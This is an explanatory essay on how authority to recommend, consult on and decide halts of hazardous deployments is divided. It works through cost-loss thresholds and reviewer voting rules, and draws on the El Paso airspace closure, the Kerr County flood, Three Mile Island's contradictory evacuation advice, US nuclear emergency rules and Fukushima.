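# Who Must Recommend Halting a Hazardous Deployment, and Who Must Be Consulted

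## Recommending, deciding, consulting and carrying out a halt

Halting a hazardous deployment means temporarily or permanently stopping a technology that is already in use and now appears dangerous. Regulators ground aircraft, manufacturers recall drugs, operators shut down reactors and AI companies withdraw models. A restriction is a milder step that lets the system keep running, but only for some users, uses or places. In either case, somebody has to recommend the step and somebody has to decide on it, and laws or company rules may require the decider to consult or inform others first. Different people often hold these duties, and they may disagree about where one duty ends and the next begins.

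Late on 10 February 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a ten-day halt to all flights over El Paso, Texas, but lifted it about eight hours later. Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser*, traced the order to a Pentagon plan to use an anti-drone laser near the city's airport before a 20 February meeting at which the two agencies were to review the risk to civilian flights. The Trump administration instead blamed a Mexican cartel's drone. The closure caused 14 flight cancellations and forced some medical evacuation flights onto other routes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon let CBP use anti-drone laser before FAA closed El Paso airspace* (2026). The FAA had not told the White House beforehand, and El Paso's representative in Congress said local officials had not been told either.

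### Five roles

A halt involves five roles, which one person may combine or five bodies may split. Someone detects the hazard. A recommender has a duty to advise stopping or restricting the deployment based on that evidence. A decider makes the final decision. Other people may have a right to give their views before the decision, or to be told about it. Someone with direct control of the equipment, such as a valve, radio or server, carries out the halt.

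Delays can occur in any of these roles. The flood that killed more than 100 people in Kerr County, Texas, on 4 July 2025 called for a public warning, not a halt, but the delay at each step can be timed separately. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported from a legislative hearing that the National Weather Service was sending flood warnings from 1:14 a.m. A volunteer fire chief asked the sheriff's dispatchers for a mass phone alert at 4:22. A sergeant approved it one minute later, and the alert went out about 40 minutes after that. The longest delay, over three hours, was between the first of those warnings and the fire chief's request.

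The fire chief could request the alert but not send it. "Stand by, we have to get that approved with our supervisor," the dispatcher answers on a recording that CBS News reviewed. A power to recommend differs from a power to stop because the danger continues after a recommendation until someone else agrees. There can be good reasons for separating the two powers. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law allocates the power to halt machines, describes the rule that California adopted after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard in the process, but the qualified operator in charge of the unit gives the order. Stopping a chemical plant abruptly can release heat, pressure or toxic gas that the running process contains, so the person who notices a hazard may not be the right person to order the shutdown.

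In *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on control of the most advanced AI, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) do not count advice as control. They ask who inside a company can stop a system, and they exclude anyone who can only recommend stopping it. This is probably too strict, as their own proposals suggest. They would have companies record every warning and who overrode it, and they think the most telling figure is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before a halt was needed. A recommendation has some force if the decider must answer it in writing, but very little if the decider can leave it unread.

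A duty to consult requires asking for a view while the decision is still open, though the decider may then go against it, whereas a duty to notify requires only a message. This difference was central to the dispute over the El Paso airspace closure. Roll Call's *Senators question Pentagon official over El Paso airspace closure* (2026) reports that the Pentagon official Mark Ditlevson argued at a Senate hearing that the law required the military to coordinate with the FAA but not to obtain its approval. He added that the Pentagon had shared data for 14 months and had notified the FAA before firing. Senator Tim Kaine replied that, by some reports, the notice came only minutes before. A few minutes is enough time to notify an agency but far too little to consult it, because its engineers could not assess anything in that time.

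Under the U.S. Code's section *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, the Secretary of Defense defines what counts as a threat "in consultation with" the Secretary of Transportation, so Defense decides and Transportation advises. But the same law also requires the two agencies to assess the risk to the airspace before the military acts, according to a letter from Senator Duckworth's office (2026). That would let the Transportation Department delay military action if it hasn't finished its assessment.

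### When a halt is worth its cost

Weather forecasters have long used a simple rule for deciding when to act on an uncertain danger. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI forecasting system, gives it in the usual form and credits the model behind it to work from 1952 and 1977: take protective action whenever the probability of the event exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss. A slightly fuller version allows for halts that prevent only part of the harm. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *C* the cost of the halt, *L* the loss if the danger is real and nobody halts, and *R* the loss that remains even with a halt. Carrying on costs *pL* on average. Halting costs *C + pR*. Halting is therefore cheaper when

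$$p > \frac{C}{L-R}$$

that is, when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of the halt divided by the loss it prevents. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) reaches the same threshold in other notation.

Suppose that halting a service costs $2 million, that the feared accident would cost $50 million, and that a halt would prevent $40 million of that. Halting is then worthwhile if the chance of an accident is above 2/40, or 5%. If engineers put the chance at 10%, carrying on has an expected cost of $5 million and halting has one of $3 million ($2 million for the halt, plus a tenth of the $10 million it cannot prevent), so they should halt. They should also expect nine in ten such halts to prove needless, which is awkward for whoever recommended them but doesn't mean the recommendation was a mistake.

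People who agree on the probability of harm can still disagree about whether to halt. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) gives the example of a 10% chance of rain, on which only people whose ratio of cost to loss is below 10% should act. In a company, the ratios may differ because other people bear much of the loss. If the firm in the example would bear only $8 million of the $40 million loss that a halt prevents, and the public would bear the rest, the firm's threshold is 25%. At a 10% risk, its executives would rationally carry on, while the public would want them to stop. This is the clearest argument for giving the decision, or at least a formal recommendation, to someone who doesn't own the product's revenue.

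The rule needs a trustworthy probability and a common scale for costs and losses. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) makes the simple comparison conditional on a perfectly calibrated forecast, in which events given a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. The paper estimates what its forecasts might be worth over a range of cost-loss ratios, but does not apply the threshold to running real roads. Road forecasters can check their probabilities against thousands of past days. There is no comparable record of reactor meltdowns, and the costs may include deaths. For reactors or new AI models, the rule is more useful for showing where two people disagree than for deciding what either should do.

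The usual rule also treats the choice as now or never. Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, objected that an official watching a hurricane can wait for the next, more accurate forecast, and that the rule gives this option no value. In the example above, suppose that a one-day test would show for certain whether the danger is real. Waiting for the test avoids a needless halt nine times in ten, which saves an expected 0.9 × $2 million, or $1.8 million. But if the danger is real, the halt comes a day late. If the delay adds $15 million to the loss, its expected cost is $1.5 million, and waiting is slightly better. If it adds $20 million, the expected cost is $2 million, and the company should halt at once.

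Halting only while the test runs is often cheaper. If a one-day halt costs $200,000 and protects people as well as a long one, the expected total falls to $1.4 million, compared with $2.7 million for waiting (with the smaller delay loss) and $3 million for halting outright. Similarly, the FAA's order over El Paso would have expired on 21 February, the day after the planned safety meeting.

When a protective action takes days to carry out, officials who wait risk finishing too late. For typical evacuation times on the Atlantic coast, *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* calculates that if officials accept no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes, at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms, and over 90% in some places. Regnier (2020) found in *What Is Six Hours Worth?* that for some regions, every six hours cut from the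 lead time can lower the false alarm rate by more than 10%. Six hours spent establishing who may give the order add six hours to the lead time, so officials must either decide earlier, using a poorer forecast, or finish late.

### Any one reviewer, or all of them

Organisations also have to choose how many people must agree to a halt. Suppose each of three reviewers spots a real danger 80% of the time and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe cases. If any one of them may halt, a danger gets through only when all three miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time, but at least one reviewer raises a false alarm in 14% of safe cases. If all three must agree, the chance of stopping a real danger falls to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%.

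| Who must call for the halt | Real dangers halted | Safe cases halted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 80% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 99% | 14% |
| Any two of three | 90% | 0.7% |
| All three | 51% | 0.01% |

Rosenbacke and colleagues admire the rocket launch, where controllers poll every station and a single "no-go" holds the countdown. Whether that suits other settings depends on how common real dangers are. With the costs used above and 100 dangerous cases in 1,000, letting any one reviewer halt saves about $3.5 billion, slightly more than the two-of-three rule and far more than unanimity. With only 10 dangerous cases in 1,000, the one-person rule produces 141 needless halts and saves about $95 million, while two-of-three saves $326 million and unanimity saves $194 million. A one-person halt makes sense where halting is cheap or danger is not rare. If halting is expensive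 and danger is rare, a second opinion may be worth the delay.

An organisation can have an unwritten unanimity rule. If a warning has to pass through three managers in turn, and each may drop it, it reaches the decider only when all three find it convincing. On the figures above, half of the warnings about real dangers would not reach the decider.

All of this assumes that reviewers' errors are independent, both on dangerous cases and on safe ones. Real reviewers tend to read the same test results, have similar training and answer to the same boss. Suppose that 15% of dangers leave no trace in the data that all three receive, and that each reviewer still catches 80% overall by doing better on the rest. The one-person rule then stops 85% of dangers instead of 99%, while unanimity stops 71% instead of 51%, because the reviewers agree more often. If they always agreed, three reviewers would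 perform exactly as well as one, so giving reviewers different evidence helps much more than adding people.

### How authority becomes unclear

Sometimes nobody has the duty to call a halt. Perez recounts how, on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened round his throat. Anyone could have pressed the marked stop button, but it was no passer-by's job. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders of the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. One better outcome is weak evidence, but the difference was publicity, since riders could already press the button. A clear duty does not guarantee action either. Pilots on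 an unstable approach are supposed to abandon the landing and go around, but Perez, citing the Flight Safety Foundation, says they do so only about 3% of the time. Unclear authority therefore cannot fully explain late halts. Still, naming a decider removes one excuse, and AI companies have been trying to do so in their published safety policies since 2023.

In other cases, two bodies hold overlapping powers. Over El Paso, the military could act against drones and the FAA could close the airspace, each without the other's consent, so a precaution taken by one agency created a hazard for the other. Roll Call noted that several outlets had reported that the military's laser was aimed at a party balloon. A second closure followed on 26 February at Fort Hancock, where the military was believed to have shot down a US border agency's drone. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the same kind of overlap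 led to contradictory public advice on evacuation.

The person in charge may also be out of reach. Kerr County's disaster plan specified who was in charge, but the county judge, who heads emergency management there, was asleep at a house outside Austin, and the emergency coordinator was ill and asleep at home. A deputy reached the sheriff at 4:20 a.m., but the sheriff did not immediately try to reach the judge. In neighbouring Kendall County, the coordinator was up at midnight watching the weather and opened the emergency centre at 4 a.m. A plan that depends on one person being awake needs a stand-in with the same powers or a trigger, meaning a condition set in advance that requires the step no matter who is on duty. Texas legislators discussed one such trigger at the hearing, in which alerts would go out automatically as the river rises.

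Finally, the holder may lack the information. According to the letter from Senator Duckworth's office, the FAA said the Pentagon had not supplied the data it needed for a safety assessment, and the letter gives this as the reason the agency had to close the airspace. Ditlevson's 14 months of data-sharing are hard to reconcile with that account, and neither side has published enough to resolve the conflict. By March the two agencies had agreed to test the laser together in New Mexico, as Ding (2026) reported in *Pentagon and FAA to conduct anti-drone laser tests*. On 10 April the FAA (2026) announced that the joint assessment had found no undue risk to passenger aircraft. On that evidence the February closure was a false alarm, and a month of joint work before the laser went to El Paso would probably have prevented it.

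## Three Mile Island, 1979: contradictory advice on evacuation

Three Mile Island is a nuclear power station on the Susquehanna River, about ten miles south-east of Harrisburg, the capital of Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 its second reactor lost cooling water and much of its fuel melted, in the worst accident in American commercial nuclear power. The reactor had shut down automatically within seconds, so officials argued about whether people living nearby should leave, rather than about halting the reactor. Over three days the governor received conflicting advice from state and federal officials, and the most drastic advice was based on a misread number.

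President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) to investigate. The commission, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, the mathematician John Kemeny, took testimony from nearly everyone who gave or received advice that week. Its chronology lets readers follow each recommendation from the evidence behind it to the person who accepted or refused it.

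### What failed in the reactor

The first pump stopped 36 seconds after 4 a.m. on Wednesday, according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, a chronology reprinted by the local watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert. The pumps fed water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Without them, pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened as designed, but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed.

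They also misread a rising water level in one part of the system as a sign that the whole system was too full, and cut back the emergency cooling water. Coolant escaped for 2 hours and 22 minutes before someone shut a second valve behind the first. By then the top of the core was dry and overheating. Inspections years later found that about half of the core had melted, although the containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside. Nobody at the plant knew on Wednesday how badly the core was damaged, so they could not tell the state.

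### Who was supposed to advise the governor

Under Pennsylvania's emergency procedure, the plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, was to telephone the Pennsylvania Emergency Management Agency, which would alert the counties and the state's Bureau of Radiation Protection. The Bureau's specialists would talk to the plant, judge the danger and recommend what to do. The governor, Richard Thornburgh, would decide, and the county emergency offices would move people.

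The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licensed the plant, had no settled place in this chain. It had more reactor experts than the state, but most were in the Maryland suburbs of Washington and depended on telephone reports from the site. Its five commissioners worked in a different building from the emergency centre where their senior staff gathered. The state's Department of Health had no direct responsibility for radiation, which mattered on Thursday.

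### Wednesday and Thursday: little radiation, worse news from the core

The plant called the state emergency agency at about 7 a.m. on Wednesday, three hours into the accident. At 7:24 the station manager declared a general emergency, the most serious category, which meant that the public might be at risk. Around the same time, a calculation at the plant gave a dangerously high dose rate for Goldsboro, a small town across the river, and state officials began to alert York County that it might have to evacuate people. Survey teams then measured the air on that side of the river and found almost no radiation, so the officials dropped the idea within the hour. Two days later, NRC staff did not check an alarming estimate against a measurement taken in the right place.

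Governor Thornburgh heard of the accident at 7:50 a.m. from Oran Henderson, the director of the emergency agency. Late that morning, Lieutenant Governor William Scranton told reporters that everything was under control, but by the afternoon he was saying that the situation was more complex than the company had first led the state to believe. The company had meanwhile vented steam without telling Scranton's office. From then on, the governor's staff distrusted the company and looked to the NRC for technical advice, which gave the NRC influence over evacuation that the state's plan had not provided for.

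On Thursday Gordon MacLeod, the state's Secretary of Health, raised evacuation from outside the chain. He had been in office for 12 days when the accident began. He spoke by telephone to an old acquaintance, Anthony Robbins, who directed the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. The Kemeny Commission could not settle what they said. MacLeod recalled that Robbins urged an evacuation, and Robbins denied having discussed one. MacLeod then arranged a conference call with Henderson, an aide to Scranton, and Thomas Gerusky, who ran the Bureau of Radiation Protection. The others saw no case for a general evacuation because the radiation outside the plant was so low. MacLeod asked about moving only pregnant women and small children, and they rejected that too.

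The same afternoon, the company was releasing slightly radioactive waste water into the river. NRC headquarters had the release stopped at about 6 p.m., but the tanks were filling. The state and the NRC spent the evening discussing who would publicly take responsibility for letting the release resume. It resumed around midnight, after a state department announced that it reluctantly agreed. The hazard was minor and both sides largely agreed on what to do, so this is one of the clearer examples from that week of a delay caused only by questions of authority.

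An NRC inspector also told reporters on Thursday that the danger was over for people off site (Walker 2004, *Three Mile Island*). At about 10 p.m. another inspector telephoned the governor's office to report that a new coolant sample showed much more core damage than the NRC had thought. Radiation readings outside the plant had barely changed, but the chance of a serious release later now looked higher. Gerusky's Bureau was reasoning mainly from the readings, while MacLeod's proposal made more sense to anyone worried about what might happen next at the reactor.

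### Friday morning: two numbers that happened to match

Early on Friday, radioactive gas was building up in a tank that held reactor coolant. James Floyd, a supervisor at the plant, decided to move the gas into storage tanks, knowing that the pipework leaked and that some gas would escape. A helicopter in place to measure the release recorded 1,200 millirems an hour at 8:01 a.m., about 130 feet above the reactor's vent stack. Floyd warned the state emergency agency that people might have to leave.

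A millirem is a thousandth of a rem, the unit that American regulators use for radiation dose. People received roughly 100 millirems a year from natural sources, and anyone breathing the air at that spot would have received that much every five minutes. But the spot was in the air above the stack, not on the ground where people were. On Thursday afternoon, a helicopter crew had measured 3,000 millirems an hour even closer to the vent, and NRC headquarters had not been greatly concerned.

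Staff at the NRC's emergency centre thought they were following a different problem. They had heard that the waste gas storage tanks were full, in which case relief valves would open and gas would keep escaping. When someone asked what that would mean for people nearby, Lake Barrett, an NRC section leader, roughly calculated a dose rate of 1,200 millirems an hour at ground level. Within seconds, staff heard that instruments at Three Mile Island had measured 1,200 millirems an hour.

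Barrett had predicted his figure for the ground outside the plant, assuming full tanks, while the helicopter's was measured in the plume over the stack, from gas that had not come from the tanks. The Kemeny Commission notes that the report that the tanks had filled was also wrong. But because the figures matched, the people in the room believed that the feared release had begun and that Barrett had estimated it correctly. They acted on the reading without first establishing where it came from.

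Whether it was reasonable to advise evacuation depends almost entirely on where the reading of 1,200 millirems an hour was taken. Under federal guidance at the time, officials were to consider protective action, such as evacuation or sheltering, when people faced a dose of between 1 and 5 rems. If the dose rate on the ground was 1,200 millirems an hour, someone outdoors would reach 1 rem in 50 minutes and 5 rems in a little over four hours, so advising people to leave was reasonable. But if the gas was a hundred times thinner by the time it reached the nearest houses, the dose rate there would be 12 millirems an hour, and it would take about 83 hours of continuous release to reach 1 rem.

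Harold Denton, who headed the NRC's reactor regulation office, directed a colleague, Harold Collins, to tell Pennsylvania that senior NRC officials recommended an evacuation. Collins reached Henderson at about 9:15 a.m. and advised evacuating people as far as ten miles downwind of the plant. The Kemeny Commission concluded that Collins had apparently chosen the distance on his own. Neither Denton nor Collins had first obtained agreement from the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie.

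### How the advice came undone

Henderson phoned Scranton, who promised to call the governor. Henderson also told Kevin Molloy, the emergency director of Dauphin County, to expect an evacuation order within minutes. Molloy had a local radio station warn listeners that an order might be coming, so the public heard about a possible evacuation before the governor had considered the recommendation.

One of Henderson's aides had meanwhile informed Gerusky, who already knew that the 1,200 millirem reading came from above the stack. A call to an NRC official at the plant strengthened the Bureau's view that nobody needed to evacuate. Two parts of the NRC were thus giving the state opposite impressions, and the part at the site had the better information. Gerusky's staff tried to call the governor's office to object to an evacuation, but the lines were jammed and they had to go in person.

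Thornburgh did not know how much weight to give Collins's message and wanted to hear from Hendrie, the head of the agency. They spoke shortly after 10 a.m. Hendrie did not support an evacuation and suggested that people within five miles downwind stay indoors for the next half-hour. Thornburgh then went on the radio and advised everyone within ten miles to stay inside. Hendrie was not much better informed than the governor, and in a meeting recorded that morning he compared the two of them to "a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions".

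Hendrie called back at about 11:40 and apologised for the staff's mistaken recommendation. Asked about evacuating pregnant women and young children, an idea MacLeod had raised on Thursday, Hendrie said that if he had a pregnant wife and small children in the area, he "would get them out", because nobody knew what would happen next. At about 12:30 p.m. Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave, and closed the schools in that area.

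Collins had told the state that a dangerous release was under way. The advice that replaced his recommendation was for the most vulnerable people to leave because, Hendrie said, the reactor was unpredictable. The cost-loss rule supports treating these people differently. If radiation does five times as much harm to a fetus as to an adult, and moving a pregnant woman costs about the same as moving anyone else, then one-fifth the probability of a release is enough to justify moving her. The advisory also asked only a few thousand people to move, so it carried less risk of traffic accidents and of harm to hospital patients.

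The governor's office had no way to limit the evacuation to those people. A telephone survey commissioned by the NRC later estimated that about 144,000 people within 15 miles had evacuated, or 39% of the population, including about 60% of those within five miles. More left on Friday than on any other day. Most evacuees said they left because the situation seemed dangerous, and most also cited confusing information. Some left because they feared over the weekend that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, so the false recommendation and the advisory don't explain every departure. Still, many times more people left than Thornburgh had asked to go, and most of them lived outside the five-mile zone.

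### What the two inquiries found

The Kemeny Commission described the emergency response as dominated by "an atmosphere of almost total confusion". It found that people without accurate information had made many of the key recommendations, and that those managing the accident were slow to grasp what was happening. Much of this resulted from poor emergency planning. Before 1979 the NRC had given such planning a low priority, partly because its officials trusted the safety systems and partly because they didn't want to alarm the public. It did not require a state to have an approved emergency plan before a plant could operate there, and Pennsylvania had no NRC-approved plan.

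County officials had plans for an evacuation out to five miles. By Friday night the NRC was asking them to prepare for ten miles and then for twenty, an area with about 650,000 people, 13 hospitals and a prison. They had to write the new plans over a weekend. Even if Collins's advice had been right, the counties would have had to improvise beyond five miles.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island recommended plans that state clearly and consistently what public officials and utilities should do when radiation escapes. It also recommended that the Federal Emergency Management Agency approve a state's plan before any new plant there was licensed, and this shaped the rules adopted afterwards.

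The NRC commissioned a second inquiry from an outside lawyer, Mitchell Rogovin, who reported in January 1980. Rogovin's team was harsher about the NRC's leadership, which it thought hardly managed the agency. Like the Kemeny Commission, it wanted to replace the five commissioners with a single administrator, who would be answerable for what the agency said in an emergency. The team also estimated that if the leaking valve had stayed open for another 30 to 60 minutes on Wednesday, a large part of the fuel would have begun to melt, and the authorities would have needed to evacuate thousands of people at least as a precaution. Later inspections showed that the fuel had in fact melted, so the estimate was too optimistic about the core, although the containment held.

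### Did unclear authority delay the advice?

The most urgent advice of the week at Three Mile Island, the recommendation to evacuate ten miles downwind, came quickly. Collins was on the telephone to Henderson within about a quarter of an hour of Barrett's calculation. The NRC's staff could act that fast because they consulted neither their own chairman nor the state bureau responsible for assessing the danger. The record therefore supports only part of the usual lesson of the accident, which is that nobody knew who was in charge and urgent advice was late as a result. Under a rule giving Denton clear authority to recommend an evacuation, Harrisburg would have received the same mistaken advice with more weight behind it.

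Nearly an hour then passed before Thornburgh and Hendrie spoke, and during that time officials began to recognize the mistake. Henderson's aide informed Gerusky, as the plan intended, because the Bureau was the state's proper source of advice on radiation. The confusion mostly hindered the correction, because jammed telephones delayed Gerusky's objection and Molloy's radio warning went out before anyone had corrected the error. But Thornburgh's doubts about Collins's standing did help by giving him a reason to call Hendrie, whereas a governor with a designated federal adviser might have followed the advice at once.

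If Barrett had been right, people outdoors downwind would have been exposed to 1,200 millirems an hour. They would have received 1 rem by about 10:05, just before the governor's call to Hendrie, and nearly 4 rems by the time of the advisory at 12:30. That is within the range at which federal guidance called for action, though far below the doses that cause immediate illness. Resisting the advice turned out well because the advice was wrong, but Thornburgh could not be sure of that at 9:15. A much simpler safeguard would have been for someone in the NRC's emergency centre to ask the plant where the helicopter was. This would have taken a few minutes and probably stopped the recommendation before it went out.

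The company, the Bureau and the NRC did not recommend an evacuation on Wednesday, when the fuel was melting, because none of them knew the condition of the core. It is hard to blame unclear authority for that. The case for blaming it is stronger on Thursday, when MacLeod, a health official with no formal role, proposed almost exactly what the governor did a day later. But the people with formal roles heard the proposal and rejected it because the evidence they had showed low radiation outside the plant. The Kemeny Commission later put the highest dose to any member of the public at under 100 millirems, so the delay probably did no physical harm.

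Governor Thornburgh complained that he had too many advisers and asked Carter for one expert to rely on. Carter sent Denton, who reached the plant on Friday afternoon and became the main source of technical advice for the governor and the press. The contradictions quickly diminished, even though Denton had ordered the mistaken recommendation only hours earlier. Denton now had sole charge of the advice, but he could also question the operators directly and find out where a reading had been taken.

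## Emergency advice after 1979: nuclear rules, Fukushima and the 2025 Los Angeles fires

After the contradictory evacuation advice of 1979, US regulators required the company running the reactor to recommend protective action and left the decision to state and local officials. On 7 December 1979, President Carter put the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in charge of nuclear emergency planning outside the plants, according to an agreement between FEMA and the NRC reprinted on CustomsMobile, a website of federal regulations. The following August, the NRC's *Emergency Planning* (1980) required operators to submit their emergency plans with those of the surrounding governments.

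The current version of that rule, *Emergency plans*, is section 50.47 of the nuclear regulations in the eCFR, the government's online edition. The NRC may not issue a reactor's first operating licence unless it finds reasonable assurance that adequate measures can and will protect the public. Each plan must assign the main responsibilities to the operator and to state and local bodies, and "unambiguously" define the duties of the plant's on-shift staff.

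### Who advises and who decides at a US reactor

In an emergency, the plant's staff first assign the event to one of four classes according to written triggers, such as a water level or a radiation reading. An unusual event, the mildest class, may have reduced the plant's safety, and an alert is a more substantial loss of safety. In a site area emergency, systems that protect the public have failed or probably will, but dangerous doses are not expected beyond the plant's boundary. In a general emergency, the core is melting or may soon melt, and the containment building may not hold the radioactive material.

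Under Appendix E to the same regulations, staff have 15 minutes to declare the emergency class after their instruments show a trigger, and another 15 to notify state and local governments. The NRC expects the notice of a general emergency to include a protective action recommendation, which is the operator's formal advice on what the public should do. Officials must then be able to decide promptly and to alert everyone within about ten miles in roughly 15 minutes. The sequence from the first reading to the sirens can therefore take 45 minutes plus the time officials need to decide. The rules set no general time limit for that decision, but in the most urgent cases the sirens should sound within 15 minutes of the operator's notice.

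Both agencies judge emergency plans against a joint manual, NRC and FEMA's *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness* (2019), better known as NUREG-0654. Supplement 3, which the NRC published in 2011 for an earlier edition, advises operators not to delay the recommendation while they confer with officials during an emergency. They should instead confer while writing the procedure and agree on details such as how long the police need to set up traffic control. A shift supervisor can then make the recommendation during an accident without asking anyone's permission.

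The operator can declare a general emergency alone but should downgrade it only after wide consultation, and only the officials can end an evacuation. It makes sense to consult more before standing down because a late all-clear usually causes expense and inconvenience, whereas a late warning can lead to deaths.

The NRC can check the operator's reasoning and is one of several advisers to the officials, but it cannot order an evacuation. It does have the power to halt a reactor, and when it explained its 1980 rule, it wrote that it would require a plant to shut down immediately whenever it believed public health or safety made this necessary.

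Some states and counties have refused to take part in planning. The NRC may still license the reactor based on the operator's own plan, and the eCFR text lets it presume that officials would generally follow that plan in a real emergency. Opponents can rebut the presumption, for example by offering an adequate government plan. If nobody does, the operator has in effect drafted the officials' decision as well as its own recommendation to them.

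### From plant condition to advice

Suppose that a reactor loses cooling and at 2 p.m. its instruments show that the fuel is melting, while the containment building is still intact. The shift supervisor must declare a general emergency by 2:15 and notify the state and counties by 2:30. The supervisor chooses what to recommend using a decision diagram that the plant has adapted from Supplement 3. The supervisor first checks whether the containment has also failed. If staff cannot immediately confirm that it has, they assume that it has not. The supervisor then considers whether anything would stop people leaving, such as deep snow that officials have already reported to the plant. If nothing would, the supervisor recommends evacuating everyone within two miles and keeping people between two and five miles downwind indoors. Everyone else in the ten-mile zone is advised to follow the news and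 prepare.

This first recommendation does not require a radiation measurement, but dose projections matter when the operator considers extending it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in *Protective Action Guides and Planning Guidance for Radiological Incidents* (2017), keeps the 1979 range of 1 to 5 rems, counted as a total over four days, and says that sheltering or evacuation should begin at 1 rem. The total includes radiation from the passing cloud, material on the ground and inhaled material.

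If a slow leak gave people four miles downwind 100 millirems an hour for eight hours, and material on the ground added 400 millirems over the rest of the four days, the projected dose would be 8 × 100 + 400 = 1,200 millirems, or 1.2 rems. That would support moving them once most people have left the inner area. If the projected dose eight miles out were a quarter as large, or 0.3 rems, people there could stay. If the leak then became five times worse, the projected dose at eight miles would rise to 1.5 rems, and the operator should recommend protective action there too.

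Supplement 3 treats a reading from the plant's release monitors as sufficient if other evidence, such as the state of the reactor, confirms a release. It also warns operators not to wait too long for field teams. A control-room crew is better placed to check a reading against other evidence than the federal staff who in 1979 acted on a reading without knowing where it came from.

In a much faster accident, the containment has failed and a large release may come within about an hour. The NRC's staff calculated that people would then be safer indoors until the plume had passed if evacuating the area would take a long time. The advice therefore depends on how quickly 90% of residents could leave.

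| Area | Containment holding | Containment and cooling both lost |
|---|---|---|
| Within 2 miles | Evacuate | Evacuate if 90% can leave within 2 hours, otherwise shelter |
| 2 to 5 miles downwind | Shelter, then evacuate after the inner area if the emergency continues | Evacuate if 90% can leave within 3 hours, otherwise shelter |
| 5 to 10 miles downwind | Follow the news and prepare | Shelter, then leave when it is safer |

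In the same calculations, moving the nearest people first worked better because they had clearer roads, although the gain was small in some scenarios. The evidence for all this comes from models and from exercises held every two years. No American power reactor has had a general emergency since 1979.

The NRC is now making its planning rules more flexible. The Federal Register's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) lets operators of small reactors and other new reactor types scale their planning zones to the hazard. If a zone ends at the plant's boundary, the federal standards for off-site plans no longer apply. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, proposed in July 2026, would remove more of the detailed requirements. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the agency's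 chairman hoped to have a final version before the commission around the turn of the year.

Outside review of such changes may shrink too. In 2007 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel, recommended the revision that produced Supplement 3. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that a November 2026 rule excludes emergency preparedness outside the plant from the panel's reviews. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless significant objections arrive first, and the commission could still ask the panel for a particular study.

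### Fukushima, March 2011

Japan also set out emergency roles in a new law after a fatal accident at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokaimura in 1999. Operators had to report emergencies to the national government, and the prime minister had to declare them. A response centre near each plant would work out the evacuation advice. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where three reactors melted down, and crippled the response centre five kilometres away.

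Two official inquiries reported in July 2012. Parliament appointed one, the National Diet of Japan's Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, and the government set up the other, a committee under the engineer Yotaro Hatamura.

At 4:45 p.m. on the first day, the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), reported that it could not confirm whether emergency cooling water was reaching two of the reactors. About an hour later, the industry minister asked the prime minister, Naoto Kan, to declare an emergency. Everyone involved knew the decision was Kan's, but he had questions about the law and then left for a meeting with party leaders. He declared the emergency at 7:03 p.m., more than an hour after the minister's request.

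At 8:50 p.m., Fukushima Prefecture had no evacuation order from Tokyo, so it issued its own for people within two kilometres of the plant, a distance it had used in drills. At 9:23, the national government ordered everyone within three kilometres to leave. Overlapping authority led to duplicate orders, but it gave the people nearest the plant 33 more minutes to leave.

Many people received neither order in time. The Diet commission surveyed more than 10,000 evacuees and found that only about 20% of residents in the town hosting the plant knew of the accident when the three-kilometre order came. The government extended the zone to ten kilometres at 5:44 the next morning and to twenty that evening, and some families had to move several times. The commission counted at least 60 deaths by the end of March among patients evacuated from hospitals and nursing homes. The EPA tells American officials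 to weigh the radiation dose against the dangers of evacuation.

The government drew these zones as circles, although it had a system called SPEEDI for forecasting where the wind would carry radioactive material. SPEEDI normally used data on how much a plant was releasing, which the loss of power had cut off. Technicians ran it anyway with an assumed constant release, which showed the plume's likely direction but not the dose. Several agencies received the maps, but Kan did not, and the public saw none until 23 March. Meanwhile, many residents of Namie, a town north of the plant, had gone to its Tsushima district, to the north-west, where some of the heaviest fallout came down on 15 March.

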